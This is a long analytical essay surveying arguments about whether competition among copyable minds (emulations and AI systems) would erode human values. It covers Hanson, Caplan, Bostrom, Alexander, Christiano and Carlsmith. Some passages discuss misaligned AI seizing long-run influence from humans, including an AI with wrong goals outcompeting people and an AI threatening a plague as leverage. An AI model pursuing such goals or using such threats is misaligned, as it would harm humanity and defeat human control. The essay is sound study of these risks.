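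He therefore fears too little competition as well as too much. In another Overcoming Bias post, he argues that capitalism is now the strongest force for adaptation and should run most of life, with norms to soften its worst effects. He opposes a world government that would protect shared human values from competition, because those values are drifting. In his view, unusual features of the present, such as open inquiry, can last only as part of a culture that survives competition.

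Falling birth rates are good evidence that modern norms do not maximize descendants. They are weaker evidence of a general decline, and Hanson states his other examples, such as overspending on medicine and rising mental illness, less firmly. The drift argument also makes the em forecast less certain. If innovation stops before anybody learns to copy workers, the em era could begin only in a later civilization.

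### Would employers want ordinary people?

Much of *The Age of Em* argues by analogy that ems will behave as humans do because they are copies of humans. Caplan objects that the copies would come from a tiny, carefully chosen group. He expects employers to pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life who serve without complaint. In that case, he says, most of the book's details are the opposite of what would happen.

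Caplan also expects these workers to be slaves. Most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them, and their makers would decide which brains to copy and what conditions each copy lived in. Caplan thinks that, morality and law aside, an owner's only selfish reason to treat workers well is not knowing how much each one can do. An owner who sets the quota too high ends up punishing workers who could not have done better. Copying removes that uncertainty. In a July 2016 Econlib post, Caplan describes an employer who runs a few dozen copies under threat of death, sees what they achieve, and then holds every other copy to that standard. Kinder treatment would cost more as the em population grew, and workers bred for docility would not rebel.

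Hanson answered that slavery would bring owners little profit when free workers already accept subsistence pay. He added that threats of pain seem to motivate only routine physical work, and that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody tortures. Caplan replied that these people can quit, and pointed to Soviet scientists who could not and who built nuclear weapons quickly while fearing for their lives. Hanson also argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people to become ems would either have to trust that others would treat them well or be killed against their will.

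Hanson also appealed to the history of slavery, but this part of his case is less secure. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of Hanson's historical statements wrong and others open to dispute.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book to find out how much depended on their disagreement. Caplan judged 80% of the claims on those pages wrong. Using Caplan's own notes, Hanson counted 63% as judged wrong, and attributed half of those judgments to Caplan's assumption that ems would be almost literally robots. On one of the pages, Hanson writes that ems can take comfort in knowing that their clan planned for most upsetting events in their lives. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Caplan comments that the ems he expects would be upset mainly by doing a bad job for their human creators.

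Caplan's best example, the Soviet physicists who built Stalin's bomb, works against part of his case. It shows that frightened people can do brilliant work, but Stalin did not choose the physicists for their humility. People who are not docile may do better in jobs that call for argument, initiative or dealing with customers. Employers could well copy submissive people for some jobs and difficult ones for others. Hanson's comparison also has a weakness, because today's most productive people became so in an economy where they were free to leave. No existing evidence shows how productive a captive and carefully selected workforce would be.

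### Would the minds stay human?

Alexander accepts most of what the book says about an em economy but doubts that the people in it would remain people. He disputes the assumption that nobody can edit an em very much. Hanson himself suggests that ems might suppress their sexual desires to save time and attention. Alexander thinks this would happen almost at once and that other changes would follow. Employers could give workers the effect of a stimulant in one region of the brain without bodily side effects. They could also control the part of the brain that produces feelings of reward, so that a worker would never want to think about anything but its task.

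The em economy would also make such editing easier to discover. Today researchers can't open up a living brain at will, and the law wouldn't let them. With ems, they could run trials on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply argues that somebody would pay for this research, because a version of a mind that does the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry, and its designers could collect a licence fee from every copy.

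Alexander places ems on a spectrum from present-day humans to what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. In that economy, automated firms make goods for other automated firms, and no person wants any of the products. For example, a mine supplies a factory that builds trucks, which carry ore from the mine. He thinks ems with heavily edited minds would be almost the same as the machines in such an economy.

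In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this does not seem to depend much on their motivation. People whose minds wander notice problems they would miss if they stayed focused. Those who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build alliances, and love and sex help people form lasting bonds. These habits survived because they helped earlier humans compete, so Hanson expects designers to repair and reuse them before trying to remove them. He gives the example of Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, and doubts that drugs to narrow his attention would make him more productive.

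This is a strong reply to the claim that edited ems would become inhuman within minutes. But it depends on how well designers understand the brain, and trials on copies would keep improving their understanding. Breaks help people because their brains tire, and a designer who found out why brains tire could remove the need for breaks. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era, so the two men may disagree mainly about how long recognizably human workers would last.

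### If the workers are AI systems

The forecast depends heavily on whether brain emulation arrives before other kinds of AI, and later events have supported Alexander's criticism on this point. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years. They said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, and he concluded that the rest would take centuries. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of researchers had produced estimates of less than 50 years. He also argued that engineers usually build their own version of something before they can copy nature's, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that did not flap its wings. Ten years later, companies run many copies of capable language models, while researchers have emulated part of a fly's brain.

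Hanson has defended the book against this possibility in an Overcoming Bias post on why the age of em will happen. He argues that old technologies often survive beside new ones, as walking has survived the car. Emulations would run on the same fast hardware as other software. In his view, they would also keep an advantage in some tasks, because brains are more tightly integrated than the software people write and matching them would take an enormous investment. He says the book would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income. He raised his estimate of the chance that it would prove a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. That estimate relies on AI improving through many small steps. He calls the idea that one team will suddenly find the key to general intelligence "pretty crazy". But gradual progress could also remove the brain's advantages one by one before anybody scans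 a human.

If AI systems fill the jobs instead of ems, the economic part of the forecast barely changes, because it requires only workers that can be copied. A program that starts, does one task and stops is much like a spur, except that its maker doesn't have to find a person willing to end. Humans would still depend on income from what they own, but they would have less reason to feel safe, because Hanson's hope for them rests partly on friendships between humans and ems, and on ems wanting to protect their own retirement.

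Hanson's description of the workers does not carry over to AI. He expects ems to marry, worship and take breaks because they are copies of people and nobody can change them much. AI developers could try to build Caplan's docile worker instead of searching the population for one. Hanson's reply to Alexander is also much weaker for AI, since an AI system need not share the human habits that he thinks designers would keep. Competition might still favour curiosity or sociability in AI systems, but the history of the human brain would no longer be a reason to expect it.

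AI would not necessarily bring back the selection pressure on cultures that Hanson wants. He says in *Our Big Oops* that human-level AI "would naturally have Malthusian wages" but would add to that pressure only if AI systems were free to develop their own cultures. If humans kept control of what AI systems valued, wages could fall to subsistence while human culture kept drifting.

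## The view that competition would remove what makes life valuable

Hanson expects friendship, humour and rest to survive in a subsistence economy because they helped earlier humans compete. Nick Bostrom argues in a 2004 essay on human evolution that competition would work against them if they stopped helping, and that people have no good reason to trust that this won't happen.

### The belief that evolution tends towards the good

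Bostrom begins with what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution, left alone, will keep producing good outcomes. People who hold this view cite past progress as evidence. Evolution started with simple replicators and went on to produce animals, consciousness, language and reason, and human culture has since added longer lives and greater wealth.

Bostrom replies that past progress may have been luck. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Everyone able to think about the question would still live on one of the remaining planets and would look back on unbroken progress from microbes to intelligent life. They would see the same history if such progress were nearly certain everywhere, so they cannot tell from their history alone how likely it was.

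Nick Bostrom argues that even if the rise of traits such as consciousness and language was inevitable, it might not continue. These traits spread because they helped animals leave descendants under particular conditions, and minds that can be copied would live under different ones. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an experiment in which selection had results the breeders did not intend. Biologists bred flour beetles for smaller populations, and the beetles evolved to have fewer young and develop more slowly, but also to eat one another more often.

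All this removes a reason for optimism without supplying one for pessimism, and Bostrom asks his readers only to be agnostic.

### The outsourcers and the drudges

One of Bostrom's two scenarios starts with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate separate functions of a mind, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect one upload's modules to another's. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and so earns more, which pushes everyone towards standard modules. An upload now rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs better than the upload could. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

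Each purchase an upload makes is sensible by itself, and no upload decides to give up consciousness, but at the end there may be nobody left to benefit. What remains could be single modules or vast colonies of them. Bostrom compares the colonies to a multinational company, which is complicated but which most people think has no feelings beyond those of its staff. He compares the single modules to parts of a brain, since a surgeon who removes a faulty part of an epileptic's brain does that part no wrong. A society made up entirely of such things could be richer and cleverer than any today and still contain nobody whose welfare mattered. Bostrom does not mind machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, but he would consider it a catastrophe if none of the machines were conscious.

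Efficiency explains why an upload would rent a module, but not why the module, or the colony it belongs to, would have no experiences. Bostrom's argument also needs the premise that the most efficient arrangement of mental functions happens to be unconscious. He presents this as a possibility nobody can rule out, which is enough to justify agnosticism but not to estimate how likely it is.

In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may stay conscious. Bostrom lists things people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship and sport. People do these things because they inherited tastes that once helped their ancestors. The fittest worker of the future might have no such tastes and spend its whole life on repetitive labour, improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This scenario requires much less than the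 outsourcing one, because nobody has to take minds apart, and workers who care only about work need only produce slightly more than workers who also care about other things.

### Tastes that selection has not caught up with

Bostrom (2009) argues that if technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, Malthus "would eventually be vindicated". He attributes today's small families to an evolutionary disequilibrium that would disappear under those conditions. People might evolve a direct wish for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control, and a culture that favoured large families could spread faster than either.

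There are already signs of such selection among humans. In the 2004 essay, Bostrom cites a study of twins which found that Catholic women had about 20% higher reproductive success than women of other religions, and that university-educated women had 35% lower success than women with less than seven years of schooling. Human generations are long enough that fashions in religion and education can reverse before selection has much effect. Minds that copy themselves could go through many generations before any fashion changed.

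However, the disequilibrium cannot explain dancing or jokes. Bostrom notes that people already spent time on such things in the Pleistocene, before farming. These habits probably benefited the people who had them, perhaps by showing others their health or wealth, but that doesn't tell us whether they would benefit a digital mind.

### What *Superintelligence* changed

The 2014 book reuses much of the essay but sets the scenarios in a multipolar world that already has superintelligent machines. It also gives owners a larger role. In the essay, uploads choose to copy themselves and to outsource, and competition selects among them, whereas in the book investors and employers decide which workers to copy. They train a few candidates for years, pick the best, and use each one as a template for millions of copies a day, so even a small improvement in a template is worth a great deal of effort.

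Bostrom suggests that investors could go further and create workers who choose to give back any pay above subsistence. A law that raised wages would then only benefit the owners. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on the book, called this idea fanciful because workers on subsistence pay have hardly anything to give back. That is true in an unregulated market, but Bostrom was considering what would happen if regulation pushed pay above subsistence.

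The book also considers workers that were never human. Engineers could build an AI that was never conscious, whereas an upload would have to lose its consciousness gradually. Bostrom thinks such an AI might also have no use for pleasure or pain, because an explicit formula for ranking possible outcomes might guide it better than a reward system inherited from animals.

The book uses the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a society full of economic and technical marvels with no one there to enjoy them. The phrase has become the usual shorthand for the whole worry. Bostrom is more guarded about the world of drudgery than he was in 2004. He says readers may find it abhorrent, worthless or merely impoverished, depending on their theory of value.

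### Dying out and falling behind

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and the activities they enjoy for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways rivals could outcompete them. The rivals might gradually take everything the eudaemonic agents own, until none of these agents are left. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero.

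Agents can fall behind without becoming poorer. Suppose they own half the world's wealth and spend enough on music and holidays that their holdings grow by 1% a year, while their rivals' grow by 2%. After 500 years they own 0.7% of the total, although they are about 145 times as rich as when they started. *Superintelligence* describes the winners of such a contest as misers who own half the city and live under a bridge.

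Bostrom counts it as a disaster if the eudaemonic agents go extinct or if their share of resources keeps shrinking. The shrinking share is bad, he argues, because their rivals would act like a fire, consuming space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already own, but nobody owns the rest of the universe yet, and the more efficient competitors would reach most of it first. He also doubts that the eudaemonic agents could defend their property forever against rivals who kept growing stronger.

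The argument about shares depends on the total being fixed. If the rivals created wealth that would not otherwise exist, a small share of a larger total could be better than all of a small one. Bostrom accepts this, saying that property-owning robots without feelings could in theory do more good than harm by increasing the resources available to everyone. He cares about how much the eudaemonic agents have, and their share matters only when one side's gain is the other's loss. That might not be the case over a few centuries of growth, but it would be in a race for a limited number of stars.

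Eudaemonic agents also might not have to fall behind, since they could invest as much as their rivals and enjoy the proceeds later.

Hanson questions whether this future would be a disaster. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject his forecasts to parents who disown a child. He allows that they may be right, but asks them first to learn how their descendants would live, what they would be proud of, and what they would criticize about people today, because foragers who lived beside farmers often despised farming life too. This is sensible advice about overworked but conscious minds, whose opinion of their own lives should count for something, but it doesn't help with the outsourcers, who would have no opinion.

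### How fast selection could work

In Hanson's example of fast selection, one line of copies keeps doubling while everybody else's numbers stay constant. Much smaller differences are enough. Suppose one type of mind has an advantage *s*, so that it leaves 1 + *s* copies in the next generation for every copy its rivals leave. If *p* is its share of the population at the start, its share after *n* generations is given by

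pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = (1 + s)ⁿ · p/(1 − p)

A type with a 1% advantage per generation would take about 924 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. Its ratio to its rivals must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase, which takes ln(9,801)/ln(1.01) generations.

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | If a generation lasts a week | If a generation lasts 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
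| 0.1% | 9,195 | 176 years | 230,000 years |
| 1% | 924 | 18 years | 23,000 years |
| 10% | 97 | 2 years | 2,400 years |

At human speed, a type with a 1% advantage takes several times as long as recorded history to take over, and no society stays the same for that long. At one generation a week, it takes over within the length of a career. A type that starts at one in a million instead of one in a hundred needs only about twice as many generations. The early stages are easy to miss, because after 200 generations, or almost four years at one a week, a type that started at one in a hundred still makes up less than 7% of the population.

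The calculation assumes that copies inherit the trait, that the advantage stays constant, and that nobody intervenes. Small departures can change the result. Suppose the faster type cares only about work, and one in every thousand of its copies develops a taste for leisure, while nobody changes in the other direction. The leisured type would then settle at about 10% of the population instead of vanishing. If one copy in a hundred changed, the faster type would slowly disappear. Bostrom worries about the opposite change, in which growth, learning or a new mental ability turns a contented mind into a single-minded competitor. He thinks error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes, but that these other changes would be much harder to prevent. He also says some people alive today would already be willing to make many copies of themselves and give up leisure, so selection could favor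 them from the start.

The advantage might not stay constant either. If an economy needs some workers who can amuse customers, those workers become more valuable as they become scarce, and their numbers stop falling. For example, if the faster type loses its advantage once it makes up half the population, the other half remains.

A firm that finds a better template can delete its old workforce and replace it overnight, which is much faster than waiting for one line of copies to outgrow another. Fear of losing can also speed up the change. Bostrom notes that a state that expects harder-working rivals to overtake it may cut back on leisure long before that happens.

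A laboratory experiment shows selection at this pace in something much simpler than a mind. In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), the writer Kaj Sotala describes how the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because the parts it had needed to survive outside the dish now only slowed its copying.

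Sotala uses Spiegelman's experiment to argue that human nature is in the same position. People tell stories and live as separate individuals because their bodies and surroundings restrict what else they could be, and technology is removing those restrictions one at a time. He goes further than Bostrom and expects every attempt to prevent this to fail. But Spiegelman's RNA only had to copy itself, while a digital worker would also have to satisfy an employer and would keep whatever traits that required. The experiment shows how quickly selection removes traits that have become useless, but not which human traits would become useless.

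### Meditations on Moloch

Scott Alexander gave the argument its most general form in the 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". He takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever keeps people in arrangements that none of them want. In his argument, competitors all want the same thing, such as profit, votes or surviving offspring, and at some point they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who make this trade do better, and the others have to follow or disappear. Once everyone has made it, nobody is further ahead than before, and the thing they gave up is gone.

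His simplest case is an island that a few rats have just reached. Food is plentiful, and the rats spend their spare time making art. After a few generations there are ten thousand of them, which is all the island can feed, and some of each new generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it soon dies out. The rats never come to dislike art, and no rat has to want this result for it to happen.

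Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops, cancer and the spread of farming, but not all of his examples involve selection. In one, every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate the arrangement, but none can safely be the first to stop. The practice continues because people fear one another, and it would continue even if every citizen were identical.

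Since most people do not live like the rats, Alexander also has to explain what has held the process back. He gives four reasons:

- There are sometimes more resources than the population can use, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and feeds everything nearby for a while.
- Bodies have limits. A slave owner who never lets his slaves eat or sleep gets less work out of them.
- Many competitions reward those who serve human wishes. A coffee grower must please the people who drink the coffee and attract people to pick it.
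- People can agree on rules and enforce them.

In Alexander's account, technology weakens the first three. Copying uses up spare resources, drugs or redesign remove the need for rest, and a robot that picks coffee more cheaply ends the grower's need to attract workers. That leaves coordination, and Alexander concludes that only a single power with human values could make that protection last. However, customers may protect more than he allows, because as long as people own most of the wealth, firms have to sell them things they want, even if machines do all the work. Alexander replies that most people would have little to spend once nobody needed their labour, which makes the outcome depend on who owns the machines.

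Alexander applied the argument to Hanson in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). He wrote that intense Malthusian competition, combined with the power to edit minds, "necessarily" removes everything that is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. Bostrom says only that these things might disappear. For his stronger claim, Alexander has to assume that editors will eventually find every improvement and that nothing people value is part of the most productive design.

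In the same essay, Alexander described how this process would end. Agents that sometimes act on principle and lose money by it would be gone within the first million years. The survivors could be tiny and extremely fast, and act almost entirely by reflex, so that an observer might take their economy for a strange kind of physics. Alexander called the later part of the essay "total crackpottery", but he saw a faint hope in this scenario. Patterns might form in the economic activity, begin to copy themselves and eventually evolve minds, as life did on top of chemistry.

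The essay on Moloch led to an academic follow-up, *Moloch*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. *Moloch* suggested studying the problem under a duller name, "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. The new name therefore adds a claim about stability that the rat story does not establish, since a larger island or a new food plant would give the rats time for art again.

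*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish. It argues that making them 95% selfish would be almost enough to let kindness win. This is a good answer for some of his cases. People who care a little about others can keep up a rule against polluting a lake if each of them gains only a little by breaking it. The reply works less well for the island, where a generous rat that raises fewer young leaves fewer generous descendants. Generosity would last there only if it also helped the generous rats survive, for example because other rats preferred to share food with those they could trust.

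## The view that good values can hold their own

Alexander's artistic rats and Bostrom's eudaemonic agents both lose because they spend time or wealth on what they value while their rivals are still growing. Carl Shulman (2012) and Paul Christiano (2013), researchers who write about the long-term future, argued that an agent who cared about the distant future would postpone that spending. In *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), Brian Tomasik accepts part of their argument.

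### Saving first and spending later

Christiano imagines one agent who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the altruist begins by making people happy, the copier will outgrow her and take nearly everything. So she gathers resources and defends herself just as he does, or finds allies to stop his expansion. She starts making people happy only when nobody can take her resources, and by then she owns as much as he does.

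Agents who delay spending can end up with far more to spend. In the earlier example, agents started with half the world's wealth, and their spending on music and holidays cut their growth from 2% a year to 1% for 500 years. If that spending was 1% of their wealth each year, they consumed about 144 times their original fortune over that period. If they had postponed it all, they would still own half of the world's wealth and have about 20,000 times their original fortune left to spend.

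Few creatures have ever behaved this way because, as Tomasik explains, evolved animals pursue short-term aims. Those that want to help others do so now, while those that want power collect it and soon take control. Human parents also cannot pass a plan on to their children unchanged. A digital mind that can plan ahead and copy itself exactly has neither problem.

Christiano concludes that "what natural selection selects for is patience", not selfishness. Investors who spend little of their returns end up richer than those who spend a lot. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it, or work for laws that will last a century rather than for victories this year. After a thousand years, the most influential people would be those who had cared about what happened that far ahead, and wishes about one's own life would have little influence.

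However, a mind with a pointless goal can be as patient as any altruist. The field's stock example is a mind that wants to turn every galaxy into paperclips. The argument therefore implies that selection doesn't favor one far-sighted goal over another, so whoever starts with the most resources determines the outcome. Christiano was hopeful because he thought people's wishes for the distant future are mostly generous, even if their everyday wishes are not.

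Tomasik is less hopeful. He agrees that strategic altruists could survive, but expects them to remain a minority among states, companies and rich individuals who plan just as carefully. An egoist who expects to live for a billion years has good reason to be patient too. Tomasik doesn't see how thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace people who already have influence and use it shrewdly. He also expects competition to remove much of today's altruism, which comes from emotion rather than strategy.

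Hanson also thinks that long views will win, but his post *Long Views Are Competitive* argues that the further ahead someone looks, the more competition constrains how she lives. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art and fall in love, as long as she doesn't walk off a cliff. If she cares about the next decade, she must also hold down a job and keep her friends. Similarly, a firm whose costs are slightly above its rivals' will probably survive the year but is less likely to last for decades. By the same reasoning, a patient altruist must live like a maximizer for as long as the contest continues, and if it never ends, she never gets to spend anything on her altruistic goals.

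### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) generalized the idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run.

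Christiano used the assumption to support an argument by another researcher, Jessica Taylor. If such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could copy the AI's methods. None of the hundred competitors would then have an edge, so each should expect to end up with 1% of the influence, and humans should keep 99% in total.

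The symmetry fails if a strategy works only for whoever uses it first. For example, a rival destroyed in a surprise attack can't copy the strategy. The symmetry also fails for some threats. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half, and the majority would gain nothing by making the same threat.

In the comments on the essay, the researcher Wei Dai argued that strategy-stealing is better seen as a goal to work towards than as an assumption. He pointed out that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that has to respect its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments. He shared a related worry that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

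Even a perfect imitator succeeds only if her successors keep her values, she can hold on to the resources she has gathered, and it eventually becomes safe to spend them.

### The cost of loyal successors

Error-correcting codes can keep copies faithful, but an exact copy is no more capable than the original. In a fast-moving economy, minds would compete by designing better minds. A mind that wants its successors to love music would have to check every new design before handing over power, while a mind willing to accept any successor could skip that check.

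Suppose two groups start with equal numbers, and each could double every generation. The careful group spends 5% of its resources on checking, so it grows by a factor of 1.9 each generation. The careless group checks nothing and doubles, but in each generation a tenth of the minds that still hold its original values lose them. After 50 generations, the careful group makes up 7% of all minds, and about 0.5% of all minds still hold the careless group's original values.

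A group that cared about its values was therefore right to check, and copying the careless group would have made things worse. This leaves a gap in the patience argument, because careless growth is worth copying only for groups that don't mind what they become. The size of the gap depends on how often new designs replace old ones. After five generations instead of 50, the careful group would still have 44%.

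A mind faces the same disadvantage whenever it risks changing. New experiences can alter someone's values, so a person who wants to keep hers may avoid learning things that her rivals learn. Copies sent far away may stop obeying. Empires lost colonies this way, though some of those colonies became very powerful and spread much of the parent country's culture.

One reply is that engineers could put a mind's goals in a separate component and copy it unchanged into every new design. Present AI systems are not built this way, and nobody can yet identify which part of one holds its goals. Another reply is that total carelessness about successors fails too, because a mind whose successors are nothing like it has passed nothing on. Selection would then favour some intermediate degree of loyalty, and the best degree might be lower where there are new resources to take or new kinds of mind to try.

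Agents with bad values also have to spend effort keeping their successors loyal to those values. A paperclip maximizer must check its successors as carefully as a music lover must, and it would likewise lose out to competitors that check less carefully. People who would be glad to see many different kinds of successor flourish have less to check, so broad values are somewhat less vulnerable to this competition than narrow ones.

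### What bargaining can fix and what it cannot

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if the problem of controlling AI were solved. He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value. Carlsmith thinks humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once AI can do everything they do. But their values could still compete, as long as AI systems worked for people as faithfully as the guard works for the parents.

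Good values could still put an AI system at a disadvantage. AI alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a system pursue the intended goals. Carlsmith points out that the goals themselves can also be a disadvantage, even when giving them to an AI requires no sacrifice. For example, the developer of a system that reliably refuses to lie gives up some performance to make it reliable, and the system also forgoes any advantage it could gain by lying.

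Carlsmith then divides the harms of competition into two kinds, which he thinks "Meditations on Moloch" doesn't separate clearly enough. The first comes from coordination problems such as arms races, in which both countries would prefer to have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. He calls these problems negative-sum dynamics. Every participant has a reason to want an agreement that ends them, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

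The other kind of harm occurs when the strategy-stealing assumption fails and good values lose because holding them is a competitive disadvantage. An agreement may not help, because the winner may have nothing to gain from one. Alexander's island could be an example of either kind. If every rat loves art and gives it up only for fear of starving, the rats have a reason to agree to limit their numbers, but a sect that wants only more rats has no reason to accept a limit.

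### Locust-like values

Carlsmith's clearest example of an unbeatable competitor is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would rather use the galaxy for paperclips. It might burn the galaxy anyway to keep up with rivals, but it would gladly sign a treaty against doing so. The locust-like agent would refuse the treaty because it wants to burn galaxies.

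It also makes no sense to show restraint in the hope that the locust will do the same. A patient altruist can copy the locust for a while, but if the race continues until all the resources are used up, none will be left for happiness.

Carlsmith admitted to his audience that this example is partly a trick of definition. He takes the outcome that others would bargain to avoid and supposes that somebody wants it for its own sake. The strategy-stealing assumption could hold against every possible set of values only if no imaginable mind had any advantage, which would be astonishing. The practical question is whether competition would ever produce a locust and give it enough resources to matter. Carlsmith sees a risk that it would, because growth and power help with almost any goal, and minds that come to want them for their own sake may compete slightly better. Selection could then favour such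 half-locusts long before a complete one appeared.

Competitiveness also depends on the contest. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. Similarly, a mind that wins races by burning its galaxies has few resources left to hold them. That wouldn't matter to a locust-like mind that only wants to spread, but it would help anyone who arrived later and found something unburned.

### Other disadvantages of good values

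Some of the failures Carlsmith lists do not require anything as strange as a locust. Good agents may have moral rules against lying or stealing that their rivals lack. He concedes that bad agents could also have rules that hold them back, so this does not always favour bad agents. But if winning requires ruthlessness, an agent with such a moral rule is at a disadvantage against one without it.

Good values face a separate problem if the best strategy involves great suffering or tyranny. An altruist with no absolute rules could copy it, but she would have to weigh the harm against everything she hopes to achieve later, while a rival who doesn't care about the harm would not. People sometimes reply that free societies have been the most successful. Carlsmith notes that this evidence covers about a century, and that untried political systems might compete better.

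Those who care for vulnerable dependants also have more to defend. An AI that wanted only paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and an AI that served humans could not make the same threat back. Machines have weak points of their own, such as power stations and chip factories, so this disadvantage might shrink or reverse. Persuasion may also favour some values over others.

Finally, reflection takes time. A mind that never asks whether its methods cause suffering can act while a more thoughtful one is still considering the question. Carlsmith points out that the hasty mind may be making a mistake by its own standards and may still win.

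How much a civilization loses by delaying to reflect depends on the contest. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates that a probe sent a billion light-years at close to the speed of light can leave a year late and still arrive first if it is faster by about one part in a billion. A century's delay would require an advantage of one part in ten million. That is a small improvement for a civilization that spends the century working on its engines, but if both sides have already reached the same top speed, the one that left first arrives first everywhere.

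### The race for unclaimed stars

Locusts and patient altruists would compete most directly over places that nobody owns yet. Hanson (1998) modelled this kind of competition as a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources, then launch "seeds" towards new oases. Whoever arrives first gets the oasis, because nobody enforces property rights ahead of the frontier. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, and that the process has run long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

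At the leading edge, where every oasis is still empty, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C · A)

R is the resources a colony has for launching seeds, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Suppose a colony has the resources to launch 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives, so that G, the number of surviving seeds, is 10. A colony that launched much earlier, with a tenth of the resources, would still replace itself, and its descendants would reach the next oases first. Colonies that use faster but riskier seeds gain in the same way. Selection keeps favoring speed over the number of survivors until G falls to 1. On average, only one seed from each oasis then survives, and nearly all the resources used on the others are wasted.

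If the colonists want the stars for some further purpose, this waste is negative-sum, and they would all gain by agreeing to slow down. In an online discussion with Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson explained that such an agreement might be hard to enforce because the frontier already moves as fast as anyone can sustain. The effort needed to catch a colonist who slips ahead therefore rises roughly exponentially with the size of the lead, so any agreement would have to take hold before the cheats left. Hanson (2008) therefore argues that the mix of "personalities" at the frontier, from those who plunder to those who conserve, depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

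Shulman replies that a patient altruist can race too. The altruist's probes need only a small extra instruction to stop expanding when the frontier closes and start creating good lives. A probe already carries an enormous library, along with engines and factories. If the instruction slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years, which is much less than the effect of chance delays.

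Even that penalty would eventually be decisive if there were always more space to reach. But because the universe is expanding, there is a limit to how far anyone can ever reach, which Sandberg puts at about 16 billion light-years. The race must therefore end, which removes most of the reason to hurry.

Carrying an instruction is a much smaller disadvantage than refusing to burn a galaxy, but a patient altruist would not always refuse, since she would burn one galaxy to gain two others. The locust's advantage comes from the exchanges she turns down, such as burning a galaxy for an even chance of gaining one. As unclaimed galaxies run out, more of the available exchanges are like this. She can then stop burning galaxies while the locust continues for smaller and smaller gains.

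Sandberg also shows how little speed extra burning can buy. If a civilization makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their speed is

v = c·√(1 − f²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Burning 90% of the mass gives 99.5% of light speed, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. That last increase of half a percent costs nine-tenths of the probes. It would still bring the survivors to a target a billion light-years away about five million years earlier, which is enough to win a race in which the first arrival takes everything. Collisions with dust may set a lower limit on speed, however, and once both sides reach it, burning more gains nothing.

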